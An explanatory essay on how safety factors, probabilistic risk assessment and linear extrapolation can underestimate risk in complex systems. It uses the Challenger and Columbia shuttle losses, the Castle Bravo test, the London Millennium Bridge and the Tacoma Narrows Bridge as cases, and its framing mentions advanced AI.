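# Why safety estimates for complex systems miss large risks: linear assumptions, engineering failures and advanced AI

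## How safety estimates are made and what "linear" means

A safety estimate is a judgement, often a number, of how likely a system is to cause serious harm. AI developers need such estimates for models they can only partly test before release, and AI is also increasingly used to help control engineering systems, as Ale and Slater noted in *Complexity for complexity* (2023). Most of the methods come from older industries. Builders make bridges and aircraft stronger than the expected loads require and express the margin as a safety factor. In fields such as nuclear power, spaceflight and offshore drilling, analysts also list the ways an accident could happen and add up the probabilities, a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

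### Safety factors

A safety factor is the load a design can bear divided by the load its designers expect it to meet. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which by calculation can resist twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* (2016), a European airworthiness rule, defines the limit load as the greatest load expected in service and the ultimate load as the limit load multiplied by the safety factor. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) normally sets the factor at 1.5, so a wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must have an ultimate load of 150 tonnes.

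The safety factor of 1.5 has no single origin. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace it to US Air Corps requirements of the 1930s. It came from flight data and the observation that aircraft with roughly that margin were flying safely. Because the figure is based on experience with particular kinds of aircraft, there is less evidence for it when a design differs greatly from them.

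Engineers do not agree on what the reserve is for. Drawing on standard accounts of structural mechanics, Hansson lists five sources of failure that the reserve is meant to cover: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Zipay and colleagues say the aerospace factor covers much less: loads above the limit, the bending that such loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within manufacturing tolerance. They exclude mistakes in the structural analysis, variation in material strength and faulty manufacture, and they regard it as luck if the extra strength saves a badly made part.

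Some of this difference is specific to aerospace, where extra weight reduces an aircraft's performance and engineers deal with material strength through separate statistical rules. But the narrower reading also has a practical reason, because margin used up by one problem can't cover another. If an error in the analysis means the wing actually fails at 125 tonnes, only half of the margin is left for a storm.

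The factor also leaves out how uncertain the load and the capacity are, as the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2017) notes in a draft guide to risk assessment for offshore drilling. The probability that load exceeds capacity depends on the spread of both. If the average load is 100 and the average capacity is 150, each with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10, load exceeds capacity in about 2 cases out of 10,000. If both standard deviations are 25, it does so in about 8 cases out of 100, nearly four hundred times as often, though the ratio of the averages is still 1.5. This calculation treats load and capacity as unrelated, which they may not be. In BSEE's example, high temperature both raises the pressure in a component and weakens the component, so the calculation underestimates the probability of failure.

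### Probabilistic risk assessment

A PRA replaces the single ratio with a list of possible accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016) sets out the steps. Analysts choose an outcome to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in a reactor core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each will happen. For each event, they work out which combinations of further failures would lead to the outcome. They then estimate the outcome's frequency by adding up the frequencies of all these accident sequences.

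An event tree is the diagram that analysts use for this. It starts from one initiating event and splits at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. BSEE gives a small example, in which the unit of time can be a year. A disturbance happens 0.1 times a year. System A should deal with it, and fails with probability 0.02. If A fails, systems B and C can still cope as long as both work, and each fails with probability 0.03. If B works and C does not, the crew can limit the damage, and fails to do so with probability 0.05. Three sequences end badly:

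| What happens after the disturbance | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails, B fails | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.03 | 0.0000600 | Severe |
| A fails, B works, C fails, crew fails | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.05 | 0.0000029 | Severe |
| A fails, B works, C fails, crew succeeds | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.95 | 0.0000553 | Limited |

The two severe sequences add up to 0.0000629 a year, or about one severe accident in 16,000 years.

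Analysts calculate such a figure from events common enough to have records, because waiting to see how often the accident happens would take too long. They use fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to failures of its components. Suppose that system A fails whenever its pump or its valve fails, and that each of these fails once in 100 demands, for unrelated reasons. The fault tree then gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, which rounds to the 0.02 in the example. The figures for B, C and the crew are conditional, so 0.03 is the probability that B fails once A has failed. If one event, such as a power cut, can disable both systems (a common-cause failure), an analyst who instead uses a figure from tests of B alone will get too small a product.

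The first large PRA, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, indicated that large pipe ruptures, which had dominated experts' thinking about safety, were not the main source of risk in light-water reactors. According to BSEE, most of the risk came from much more ordinary disturbances, which happen so often that the systems that handle them must be very reliable.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that PRA is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but that in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure. For example, if every frequency in the table is ten times too low, the order of the sequences stays the same and a designer still knows which system to improve first, but the total rises from one accident in 16,000 years to one in 1,600. Doorn and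 Hansson would keep safety factors alongside PRA, for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. The NRC also warns against reducing the results to a single number, and presents each frequency as a range of values.

### Complex systems

A PRA divides a plant into parts, estimates how likely each part is to fail and combines the estimates. How well this works depends on how the parts interact. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a complex system as one with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer the properties of the whole.

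Simon argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts interact strongly within each subsystem but only weakly between subsystems, so an analyst can study each subsystem almost on its own. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that nonlinearity makes it hard to separate the effects of connected subsystems, because small differences at the start can lead to large differences in the result. Both descriptions can fit the same machine at different times. Pumps and cables that don't affect each other in normal operation interact strongly when a fire reaches both. Most test results come from normal operation, so they don't show this interaction.

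Experience with PRA supports this. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* finds the method generally effective for failures that spread along the connections engineers designed into a system, but typically ineffective for interactions that have little to do with those connections. One of its examples of such an interaction is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam came off the external fuel tank at launch and punctured the edge of the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole on re-entry.

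### Three meanings of "linear"

Critics of safety estimates often call them linear, and they can mean quite different things by it.

In the mathematical sense, a response is linear when it is proportional to its cause, as when doubling the weight on a spring doubles how far it stretches. Many harmful effects are not linear, which changes how much protection a safety factor gives. A moving car's energy, for example, grows with the square of its speed, so a crash barrier that can absorb 1.5 times the energy of a car at 100 km/h reaches its limit at about 122 km/h. A 50 per cent margin in energy is therefore only a 22 per cent margin in speed. Aviation rules allow for some of these effects. If a structure bends enough under load to significantly change how the load is distributed, the Code of Federal Regulations requires designers to take that change into account.

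Forecasters use "linear extrapolation" to mean continuing a trend as a straight line. The line can be on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity instead of adding to it. A straight line represents exponential growth or decay if only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a power law, y = ax^b, if both axes are. Suppose that a machine's failure rate drops from 8 to 4 to 2 per thousand hours as its developers extend testing from 10 to 100 to 1,000 hours. Those points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and extending the line gives a rate of 1 per thousand hours after 10,000 hours of testing. The failure rate isn't proportional to testing time, but the forecast still depends on the line staying straight beyond the 1,000 hours tested.

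Accident researchers use "linear" in a third sense, to describe an accident that runs along a single chain of causes. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. On the assembly line, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. The chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a failure can spread by routes outside the production sequence. By Perrow's account, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant resulted from four failures that operators could easily have handled one at a time.

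Ale and Slater say that fault trees describe only "linear" interactions in this sense. A tree can have thousands of branches, but the analyst fixes the order of events along each one in advance, and nothing loops back. They are also wary of making models more realistic, because the closer a model comes to the real system, the more it shares the system's intractability, until its users may need a simpler model to understand it.

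A system can be linear in one sense and not in another. Perrow classes a dam as linear because people can understand what happened when one part fails. But the dam's response to rising water can be nonlinear, since the last few centimetres before water runs over the top can matter more than all the metres below.

### How far a straight line can be trusted

For proportional responses and straight-line trends, calculus gives the size of the error. Let f(x) be the effect under condition x, and let d be the change in that condition. The slope of the curve at x is f′(x), and f″(x) is the rate at which the slope itself changes. The first-order approximation continues the curve along its slope:

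f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)d

The leading term the linear estimate omits is ½f″(x)d². Because d is squared, a step ten times as long makes the error about a hundred times as large.

For example, the power that wind carries grows with the cube of its speed. Let f(x) = x³, where x is the speed in metres per second and f(x) is the power in arbitrary units. At 10 m/s, the power is 1,000, the slope is 300, and ½f″ is 30.

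| Wind speed | Straight-line estimate | True value | Shortfall | ½f″(x)d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 m/s | 1,030 | 1,030.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 11 m/s | 1,300 | 1,331 | 31 | 30 |
| 20 m/s | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

At 11 m/s the straight line is about 2 per cent too low, which an engineer with ordinary instruments might mistake for noise. At 20 m/s it gives half the true value, and adding the correction term is no longer enough because further terms in d have become large. Tests between 10 and 11 m/s would have given little warning of an error this large.

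Linear estimates are sound for small changes inside the validated range, meaning the conditions under which someone has checked a model's predictions against tests. There the straight line is easy to compute and check, and its error is often smaller than the other uncertainties. This is why the Code of Federal Regulations requires aircraft makers to validate their methods of calculating loads with measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. In practice, it is hard to know where the range ends. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the models that predicted foam damage to the shuttle's wing had not been adequately validated over the whole range of flight conditions, and the shuttle's O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, raised a similar problem with cold. A range can also have gaps in the middle, as when a part has passed separate tests at high temperature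 and under heavy load but has not been tested under both at once.

Linear estimates can also be too high, which can lead to needless expense rather than unexpected danger. When f″(x) is negative, the curve bends below the straight line, so the true value is lower than the estimate. If a flood one metre deep destroys 40 per cent of the value of a house, a proportional estimate for three metres is 120 per cent, which is impossible. Adding probabilities can also overestimate risk. For the pump and valve above, 0.01 + 0.01 is almost exactly right, but if each failed with probability 0.6, the sum would be 1.2, while the true probability of at least one failure would be 0.84.

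A curved formula can also be badly wrong far from the point it is built around. Adding the correction term to the wind example gives the parabola 1,000 + 300d + 30d², which stays within one unit of the true power from 9 to 11 m/s. At 20 m/s it is still 1,000 units too low, and in still air, where d is −10, it gives 1,000 when the true power is zero. Hansson describes the same problem with the strength of materials. Engineers often have too few test data to tell whether a gamma or a lognormal curve, both standard choices, describes the variation. The choice hardly matters for typical samples, but the two curves can give very different probabilities for the rare, very weak samples that are most likely to break.

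## Extending a fitted curve past the tests behind it

NASA relied on formulas fitted to limited tests to judge damage to the space shuttle's booster seals before the loss of Challenger in 1986, and to judge a debris strike during Columbia's last flight in 2003. People often cite a third case, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which released about twice the energy its designers had calculated, but the usual account of that error is false.

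### The O-ring erosion formula

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty shielded them from the hot gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reports in *An Accident Rooted in History* that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, the gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into one. More damage followed, and by 1984 engineers were calculating how deep the erosion could go.

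The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, took the calculation apart in an appendix to its report. As Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, explains, the engineers supposed that a jet of hot gas struck the ring, and worked out the heat at the point of impact from reasonable physical laws. The next step had no physical theory behind it. They took data on a similar material, plotted erosion against heat on logarithmic axes, saw something like a straight line and used its slope as an exponent:

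erosion = constant × heat^0.58

Some of the data points were twice as high as the fitted curve and some were half as high. Scatter like this can look modest on logarithmic axes, where a factor of two takes up less than a third of the space of a factor of ten. The curve's exponent is below 1, so twice the heat gives only about 1.5 times the predicted erosion, but errors in the heat and the curve can still combine to destroy a ring. Suppose that the formula predicts erosion through a third of a ring's radius. If the jet delivers twice the expected heat, the prediction rises to half the radius, and a ring that erodes twice as much as predicted loses the whole radius. Feynman adds that nobody could predict the strength of the jet, which depended on holes in the putty, and that the formula's other constants were about as uncertain.

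Thiokol put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about three times the pressure in the booster, and NASA kept flying based on this comparison. The two depths differ by only about 5 per cent, and the scatter Feynman describes is many times larger than that.

On flight 51-B in April 1985, a ring in one of the joints at the booster's nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the commission that 0.090 inches was the most a ring could erode if it sealed. This one had never sealed, so gas kept flowing past it and removed far more rubber. The backup ring also eroded somewhat, but it held. The calculation covered only a jet of gas striking a ring that had sealed, so a more accurate exponent would not have helped.

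### A "safety factor of three"

On flight 51-C, in January 1985, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. In an earlier experiment, engineers had found that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep. When officials later reviewed whether Challenger was safe to fly, they divided the second depth by the first and said there was "a safety factor of three".

Feynman found this use of "safety factor" strange. The designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion meant the joint was not behaving as planned. He compared it with a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but no engineer would say it has a safety factor of three.

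The ratio was no reason for comfort, because officials did not know whether the next erosion could be deeper than the last. The damage varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody understood why.

The safety factor also depended on which numbers were divided, and that choice was fairly free. Mulloy told the commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst erosion in a joint between segments was 0.053 inches, "a factor of two and a half". Keel, one of the questioners, pointed out that NASA's own flight reviews had compared 0.095 with 0.090, a factor of 1.06. A chart from the hearings, published by NASA, describes the erosion of the backup ring on flight 51-B as "only 1/4 of the estimated safe depth", which by the same reasoning would be a factor of four. All three factors describe rings of the same design, and the largest comes from one of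 the most worrying cases of damage.

Feynman found a similar problem in the shuttle's main engines, where the safety factor gradually shrank. The original rule, which followed the practice of the US aviation regulator, certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. Then turbine blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A new rule limited blades to the same 1,375 seconds, which reduced the factor from 2 to 1 at best. Recent tests had found cracks at 1,150 seconds, which would make it about 0.84.

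The unit of time also depended on an estimate. The shuttle had mostly flown at 104 per cent of its rated power, and full power was 109 per cent, so engineers counted time at 104 per cent as half as much time at full power. This assumes that raising power by about 5 per cent halves a blade's life. The engineers based the conversion on some data about the blade material, and nobody had studied how uncertain it was.

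### The flights without damage

Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 with its booster joints at about 31°F (−1°C). The coldest earlier flight, 51-C, launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C) and damaged more O-rings than any other earlier flight.

Cold slowed the recovery of the rubber rings that sealed the booster's joints. Pressure at ignition opened the joints slightly, and the rubber had to spring back against the metal within a fraction of a second to maintain the seal. Thiokol measured this on a test bench in 1985. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A straight line through the first two results would have predicted 4.8 seconds at 50°F. The launch was 19 degrees colder than the coldest of these tests.

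On the evening before the launch, engineers and managers from Thiokol and NASA discussed the cold by telephone for three hours. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the data they used, from the introduction to a 1989 statistical reanalysis by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. They had a plot of temperature against damage to the rings in the joints between segments (the field joints). It showed only the seven flights with damage: three incidents at 53°F, one each on flights at 57, 58 and 63°F, one each on two flights at 70°F, and two at 75°F. The points form a rough U, and the participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Some still wanted to wait for warmer weather, but Thiokol finally recommended launching.

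They had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights carried no information about temperature. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights for which there are data, and grouping them by temperature gives a very different picture:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with ring damage would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250. The U shape depended on one flight at 75°F that damaged two rings, and Cherry wonders whether people would have read even the incomplete plot correctly if that flight had damaged only one.

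Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent. The 31°F estimate is far higher than the 1 in 100 that working engineers gave Feynman for the loss of a shuttle from any cause.

A simpler calculation of the same kind shows where such a figure comes from. It appears in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, which the committee wrote after the accident and offered only as an illustration of the method. It starts with a logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of damage. If p is the probability that gas erodes the first ring in a field joint and t is the temperature in °F, the fitted line, for the pressure that NASA was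 then using to check the joints for leaks, is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

At 53°F this gives p = 0.33, or about two of the six field joints, which is what flight 51-C had suffered. At 31°F it gives 0.95. The committee then multiplied by the probabilities of the later steps:

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the first ring | 0.95 | The fitted line, extended to 31°F |
| Gas also gets past it | 0.292 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
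| Gas erodes the backup ring | 0.286 | 2 of 7 such cases |
| The backup ring fails | Unknown | No case before Challenger |

If the last probability is one in four, each joint fails with probability 0.02, and the chance that at least one of the six fails is about 11 per cent. Under the same assumption, the committee gives a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 12 per cent.

These statisticians also extended a fitted line well beyond its data, which is the obvious objection to their work. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step from flights at 53–81°F to a launch at 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". Leak-check pressure had changed as well as temperature. The commission found that damage to field joints became much more common after NASA raised the pressure to 200 psi, which tended to blow holes in the putty. The committee found no significant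 effect of pressure once its model accounted for temperature, and called this result curious.

So the 13 per cent deserves some of the same suspicion as the erosion formula. But the case for waiting did not depend on an accurate figure. The committee's 90 per cent interval for erosion at 31°F runs from 0.5 to 1, and even the low end means three eroded rings among the six joints, more than on any earlier flight. Officials who wanted to launch needed the joints to work at a temperature at which they had never flown, and neither the flights nor the bench tests supported that.

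### Foam and the Crater model

While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers tried to estimate the damage from the fuel-tank foam that had hit its left wing (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003). Boeing's analysts worked out from film of the launch that the foam had been travelling at roughly 750 feet per second (230 m/s), and they took its volume to be about 1,200 cubic inches (20 litres).

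For the heat-resistant tiles under the wing, the analysts used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will go:

depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's compressive strength and density. Engineers wrote the first version of the equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft, and adapted it to the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985.

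The largest piece of debris in the tests behind Crater had a volume of 3 cubic inches, about 1/400 that of the foam that hit Columbia. For pieces of the same shape, L/d is constant and the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as wide, so the formula gives a hole 7.4 times as deep. The tests could not show whether real damage keeps growing at that rate. They also used only single tiles, while a 20-inch block of foam can hit several at once.

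The foam's density, speed and ratio of length to diameter were within the formula's stated limits, but its diameter was 6 inches, against a limit of 2. Someone checking the inputs one at a time would have found only one outside its limit, and might not have realised how far the whole event was from anything in the tests.

Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle. Yet foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights. On one of those flights, three months before, the missing piece measured about 240 cubic inches, 80 times the volume of the largest test piece.

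Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. The formula doesn't account for the bottom layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the rest. Crater had also predicted deeper holes in the tests than the debris actually made, so they considered it conservative.

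The first reason is physical, and a stronger layer would reduce the damage, but the engineers only judged that it would stop the foam and did not calculate it. The second reason is a further extrapolation, because the engineers knew that Crater overestimated the damage from small debris and assumed that it would do the same for debris 400 times larger. In the board's view, the model's precision outside its validated limits is unknown. The overestimate could have grown with debris size, shrunk, or become an underestimate.

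This way of reading the model also made its predictions unlikely to alarm anyone. A prediction of shallow damage would presumably have been reassuring, and when the model predicted deep damage, the engineers attributed part of the depth to its tendency to overestimate. They did recognize some uncertainty. They knew that some parts of the underside, such as the seals around the landing gear doors, were weaker than others, and they wanted pictures of the wing in orbit.

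The fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels instead of tiles. Crater does not apply to those panels, so the accident does not show that Crater was right or that the engineers should have believed it. For the panels, the engineers had a similar formula based on 1984 tests with small cylinders of ice, because people then considered ice the only realistic threat. According to the formula, debris would break through at any angle above 15 degrees. In a separate study of the foam's possible paths, one path hit the front edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts concluded that it would not break through even at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did any further analysis of the panels, and mission managers never received a full account of the assumptions.

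At a given speed, raising the impact angle from 15 to 21 degrees increases the part of the speed directed into the surface by about 38 per cent, and the energy that goes with it by about 92 per cent. Ice is about 24 times as dense as the foam in the analysis. But the ice cylinders had a volume of about 2.3 cubic inches, so the foam was more than 500 times larger and weighed about 22 times as much. Weight alone doesn't determine the damage, because soft foam spreads its blow over a wider area. Still, the analysts adjusted for the foam's lower density, which made it look safer than ice, even though the difference in size was much larger.

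### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test in the Pacific in March 1954 yielded 15 megatons, roughly twice the predicted amount. It remains the most powerful US nuclear test.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction involving the lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel, and that this reaction doubled the yield. Neutrons turn lithium into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Slow neutrons can do this only with the rarer isotope, lithium-6, but fast neutrons can also do it with the common isotope, lithium-7. This explanation appears in popular histories and in internal documents at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

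Circumstantial evidence supports this account. The designers had poor data on lithium-7, which Los Alamos corrected just after the surprise. In the month of the test, a published paper put the lithium-7 reaction at 50 millibarns, a measure of how readily a reaction happens, although that figure covered only one of the ways it can occur. By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate to 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302.

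Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say the lithium-7 explanation is false. When Los Alamos, where they work, ran the problem through its modern computer codes, the lithium-7 reactions did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield. They then asked the Lawrence Livermore laboratory for an independent check, and its codes gave similar results. The paper does not give the size of the lithium-7 contribution, so outsiders cannot check the calculation. But two laboratories with separate codes agree, and the older explanation rests mainly on the coincidence in timing.

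A large error in an input need not cause a large error in the result. Suppose a reaction is predicted to supply 2 per cent of the total energy, but is really six times as strong as the designers thought. The total is then 10 per cent higher than predicted.

Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real cause may be a fault in the equations of state, which describe how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat. They say the full reason may never be known, because few documents survive on how the designers resolved the discrepancy.

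The Bravo test shows that experts with a detailed physical model can be wrong by a factor of two when they build something new. It does not show whether they left out a process, used bad data or stretched a formula too far, so anyone who cites it as an example of one of these is guessing. For decades, people explained the error by saying that the designers had wrongly assumed one ingredient was harmless, but the evidence no longer supports that explanation. It lasted because it was plausible. After the test, scientists found a number that really had been wrong, and many people took it for the cause.

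### Data range, missing physics and warnings

In all three cases, people relied on a calculation in place of a test that nobody had done. Comparing the new conditions with the tested ones would have caught some of the errors and missed others. Crater's limits were on record, and 1,200 cubic inches is far outside a range that ends at 3. Similarly, 31°F was far outside the range of earlier flights, none of which had been colder than 53°F. But the 0.171 inches of erosion on flight 51-B happened at 75°F, well inside the range of earlier flights. An engineer who refused to extrapolate in temperature would still have been surprised, because the calculation assumed that the ring had sealed. Finding that kind of error requires checking a formula's assumptions as well as the range of its data. For Bravo, nobody can say which of the two checks would have helped.

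The shuttle programme had warnings before both accidents, and people used past experience to play them down. Officials derived a margin of safety from the depth of the damage to the O-rings. Before Columbia was lost, the warning came from a model, and engineers discounted its output because it had overestimated the damage from small debris. A rule for heeding anomalies is of little use when the accident is the first anomaly, and Bates and Chadwick mention no comparable warning before Bravo.

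## Thresholds: when a small further increase changes the behaviour

A threshold is a value of some condition beyond which a system behaves differently. Test results below it can follow a smooth, gentle curve that gives little sign of the change. A runaway reactor has crossed a threshold, and researchers disagree about whether abrupt gains in AI task scores are similar. A footbridge in London is a simpler example because its engineers measured what had gone wrong.

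### The London Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge crosses the Thames on unusually flat suspension cables. On its opening day, 10 June 2000, up to 100,000 people walked over it, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from the design firm Arup, reports that the deck swayed sideways when a large crowd was walking and settled when the crowd thinned or stood still. Many people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The bridge closed two days later.

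Arup then tested walkers on moving surfaces in laboratories and crowds on the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July. To measure the walkers' effect, according to *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, the engineers had a constant number of people walk steadily over each span, at a pace that matched its natural sway. The average sideways force from each walker turned out to be proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

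F = K × V

This force acts in the direction in which the deck is already moving. Damping, the resistance that drains energy from a vibration, is also proportional to speed but acts the opposite way, so each walker cancels a little of it. If c is the damping of the empty bridge and N is the number of walkers,

net damping = c − NK

When N is below c/K, the net damping is positive and a small sway dies away. Above c/K, the sway grows exponentially.

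In later tests, walkers joined the bridge at an average rate of one every 7 seconds (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021, *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*). The sway became marked when about 160 people were on the bridge. The table shows the formula's results for a critical crowd of 160, assuming that a small sway on the empty bridge halves every 10 seconds.

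| Walkers | Net damping (empty bridge = 100) | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Halves every 10 seconds |
| 80 | 50 | Halves every 20 seconds |
| 120 | 25 | Halves every 40 seconds |
| 150 | 6 | Halves every 160 seconds |
| 160 | 0 | Stays the same size |
| 170 | −6 | Doubles every 160 seconds |
| 200 | −25 | Doubles every 40 seconds |

Each walker removes the same amount of damping, so the damping falls in a straight line as walkers are added. For a steady rhythmic push at the bridge's natural frequency, the sway is inversely proportional to the net damping, so it grows by more with each added walker. If the sway measures 1 on the empty bridge, it is 1.5 with 50 walkers and 2.7 with 100. A line through the last two results predicts 3.9 with 150 walkers, but the true figure is 16. An engineer who measured the damping in the same two tests would get 69% and 37.5% of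 the empty bridge's value, and a line through those reaches zero at 160 walkers. Linear extrapolation can therefore find this threshold if the engineer knows to apply it to the damping rather than the sway.

Before 2000, engineers gave little attention to sideways vibration, because a walker's sideways force is about a tenth of the vertical force and they assumed that the forces from uncoordinated steps would mostly cancel. Yet Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges that crowds have made sway sideways, with detailed reports going back to 1972. On the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, 73 walkers produced a peak acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and 145 produced 1.2 m/s², so roughly doubling the crowd increased the acceleration sixfold.

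A larger safety factor against the crowd's weight would not have helped, since the Millennium Bridge moved vertically just as its designers had predicted. Preventing the sideways swaying by stiffening the bridge would have required about three times its lowest sideways frequency, and so about nine times the stiffness. Arup instead added dampers designed for 2 people per square metre. The opening-day crowd had reached at most 1.5. Tests had shown that above about 1.8 people per square metre, a crowd is too tightly packed to walk normally and pushes less, so the design covers the worst crowd the bridge is likely to carry.

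### Do the walkers have to fall into step?

Arup's engineers thought the sway built up because people fell into step. In the Ingenia account, a few people step in time by chance and the deck moves slightly. People then find it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck, which makes it move more. In 2005 the mathematician Steven Strogatz and colleagues published a model of this process that gave a critical crowd size close to the one in the test, and the bridge became a standard example of synchronisation.

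The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested another cause four days after the opening. People trying to keep their balance on a moving surface can make it move more, as when several people stand up at once in a small boat. Belykh and colleagues give a mechanism for this. If two walkers put their feet down at the same moment in mirror-image positions, their sideways forces cancel. If the deck then moves to the left, one walker's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The forces no longer cancel, and the difference acts in the direction of the deck's motion, even though neither walker has changed the timing of their steps.

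Belykh and colleagues simulated a bridge in three computer models, adding walkers one at a time, up to 275. In the first model, the walkers cannot adjust their timing, but the bridge still becomes unstable when the net damping reaches zero. In the third, the walkers fall into step easily, but only after the sway has started to grow.

Observations of real bridges mostly fit this. Video of a crowd on the Toda Park Bridge in Japan suggested that at most 20 per cent of the people were in step. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways vibrations at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) notes that people on the Millennium Bridge repeatedly fell in and out of step with the deck. A video of the bridge's opening day shows people's heads and shoulders rocking together, but it doesn't establish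 that their feet were landing together.

Some doubt remains. An earlier study, which used the third model with a fixed crowd in each run, gave qualified support to synchronisation. The newer results also vary widely, and at some combinations of walking pace and bridge frequency a walker adds damping. There is little experimental evidence on how people place their feet on a moving deck. But walkers who cannot synchronise still set the model bridge swaying, so the threshold does not require synchronisation, although synchronisation can make the sway worse afterwards.

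The two explanations differ on which bridges are at risk. People would have to slow their steps by a factor of about 2.5 to keep time with a bridge that sways at 0.4 cycles per second, so the synchronisation theory implies that such a bridge needs no precautions. Belykh and colleagues consider that conclusion dangerous. Arup's tests found no lower limit to the frequencies at risk, which fits the balance explanation better than Arup's synchronisation theory.

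### Slender bridges and the thirty-year pattern

A series of designs can also cross a threshold if engineers keep changing a successful type in the same direction. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed in the wind on 7 November. Its main span was 2,800 feet (853 m) long, about 72 times the width of its 39-foot deck. The Golden Gate Bridge, which opened three years earlier, has a longer span of 4,200 feet, but that is only about 47 times the width of its 90-foot deck. Someone who checked only the new span's length would have found it well within what engineers had already built.

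Designers then treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push. Wind could also twist the decks of older bridges, but these were heavier and stiffer, so the effect was too small to matter. The Tacoma Narrows deck was light, narrow and shallow. In a wind of about 40 miles an hour it began to twist, which changed the airflow so that the wind twisted it further. As with the crowd in London, the motion grew once the wind added more energy in each cycle than damping removed.

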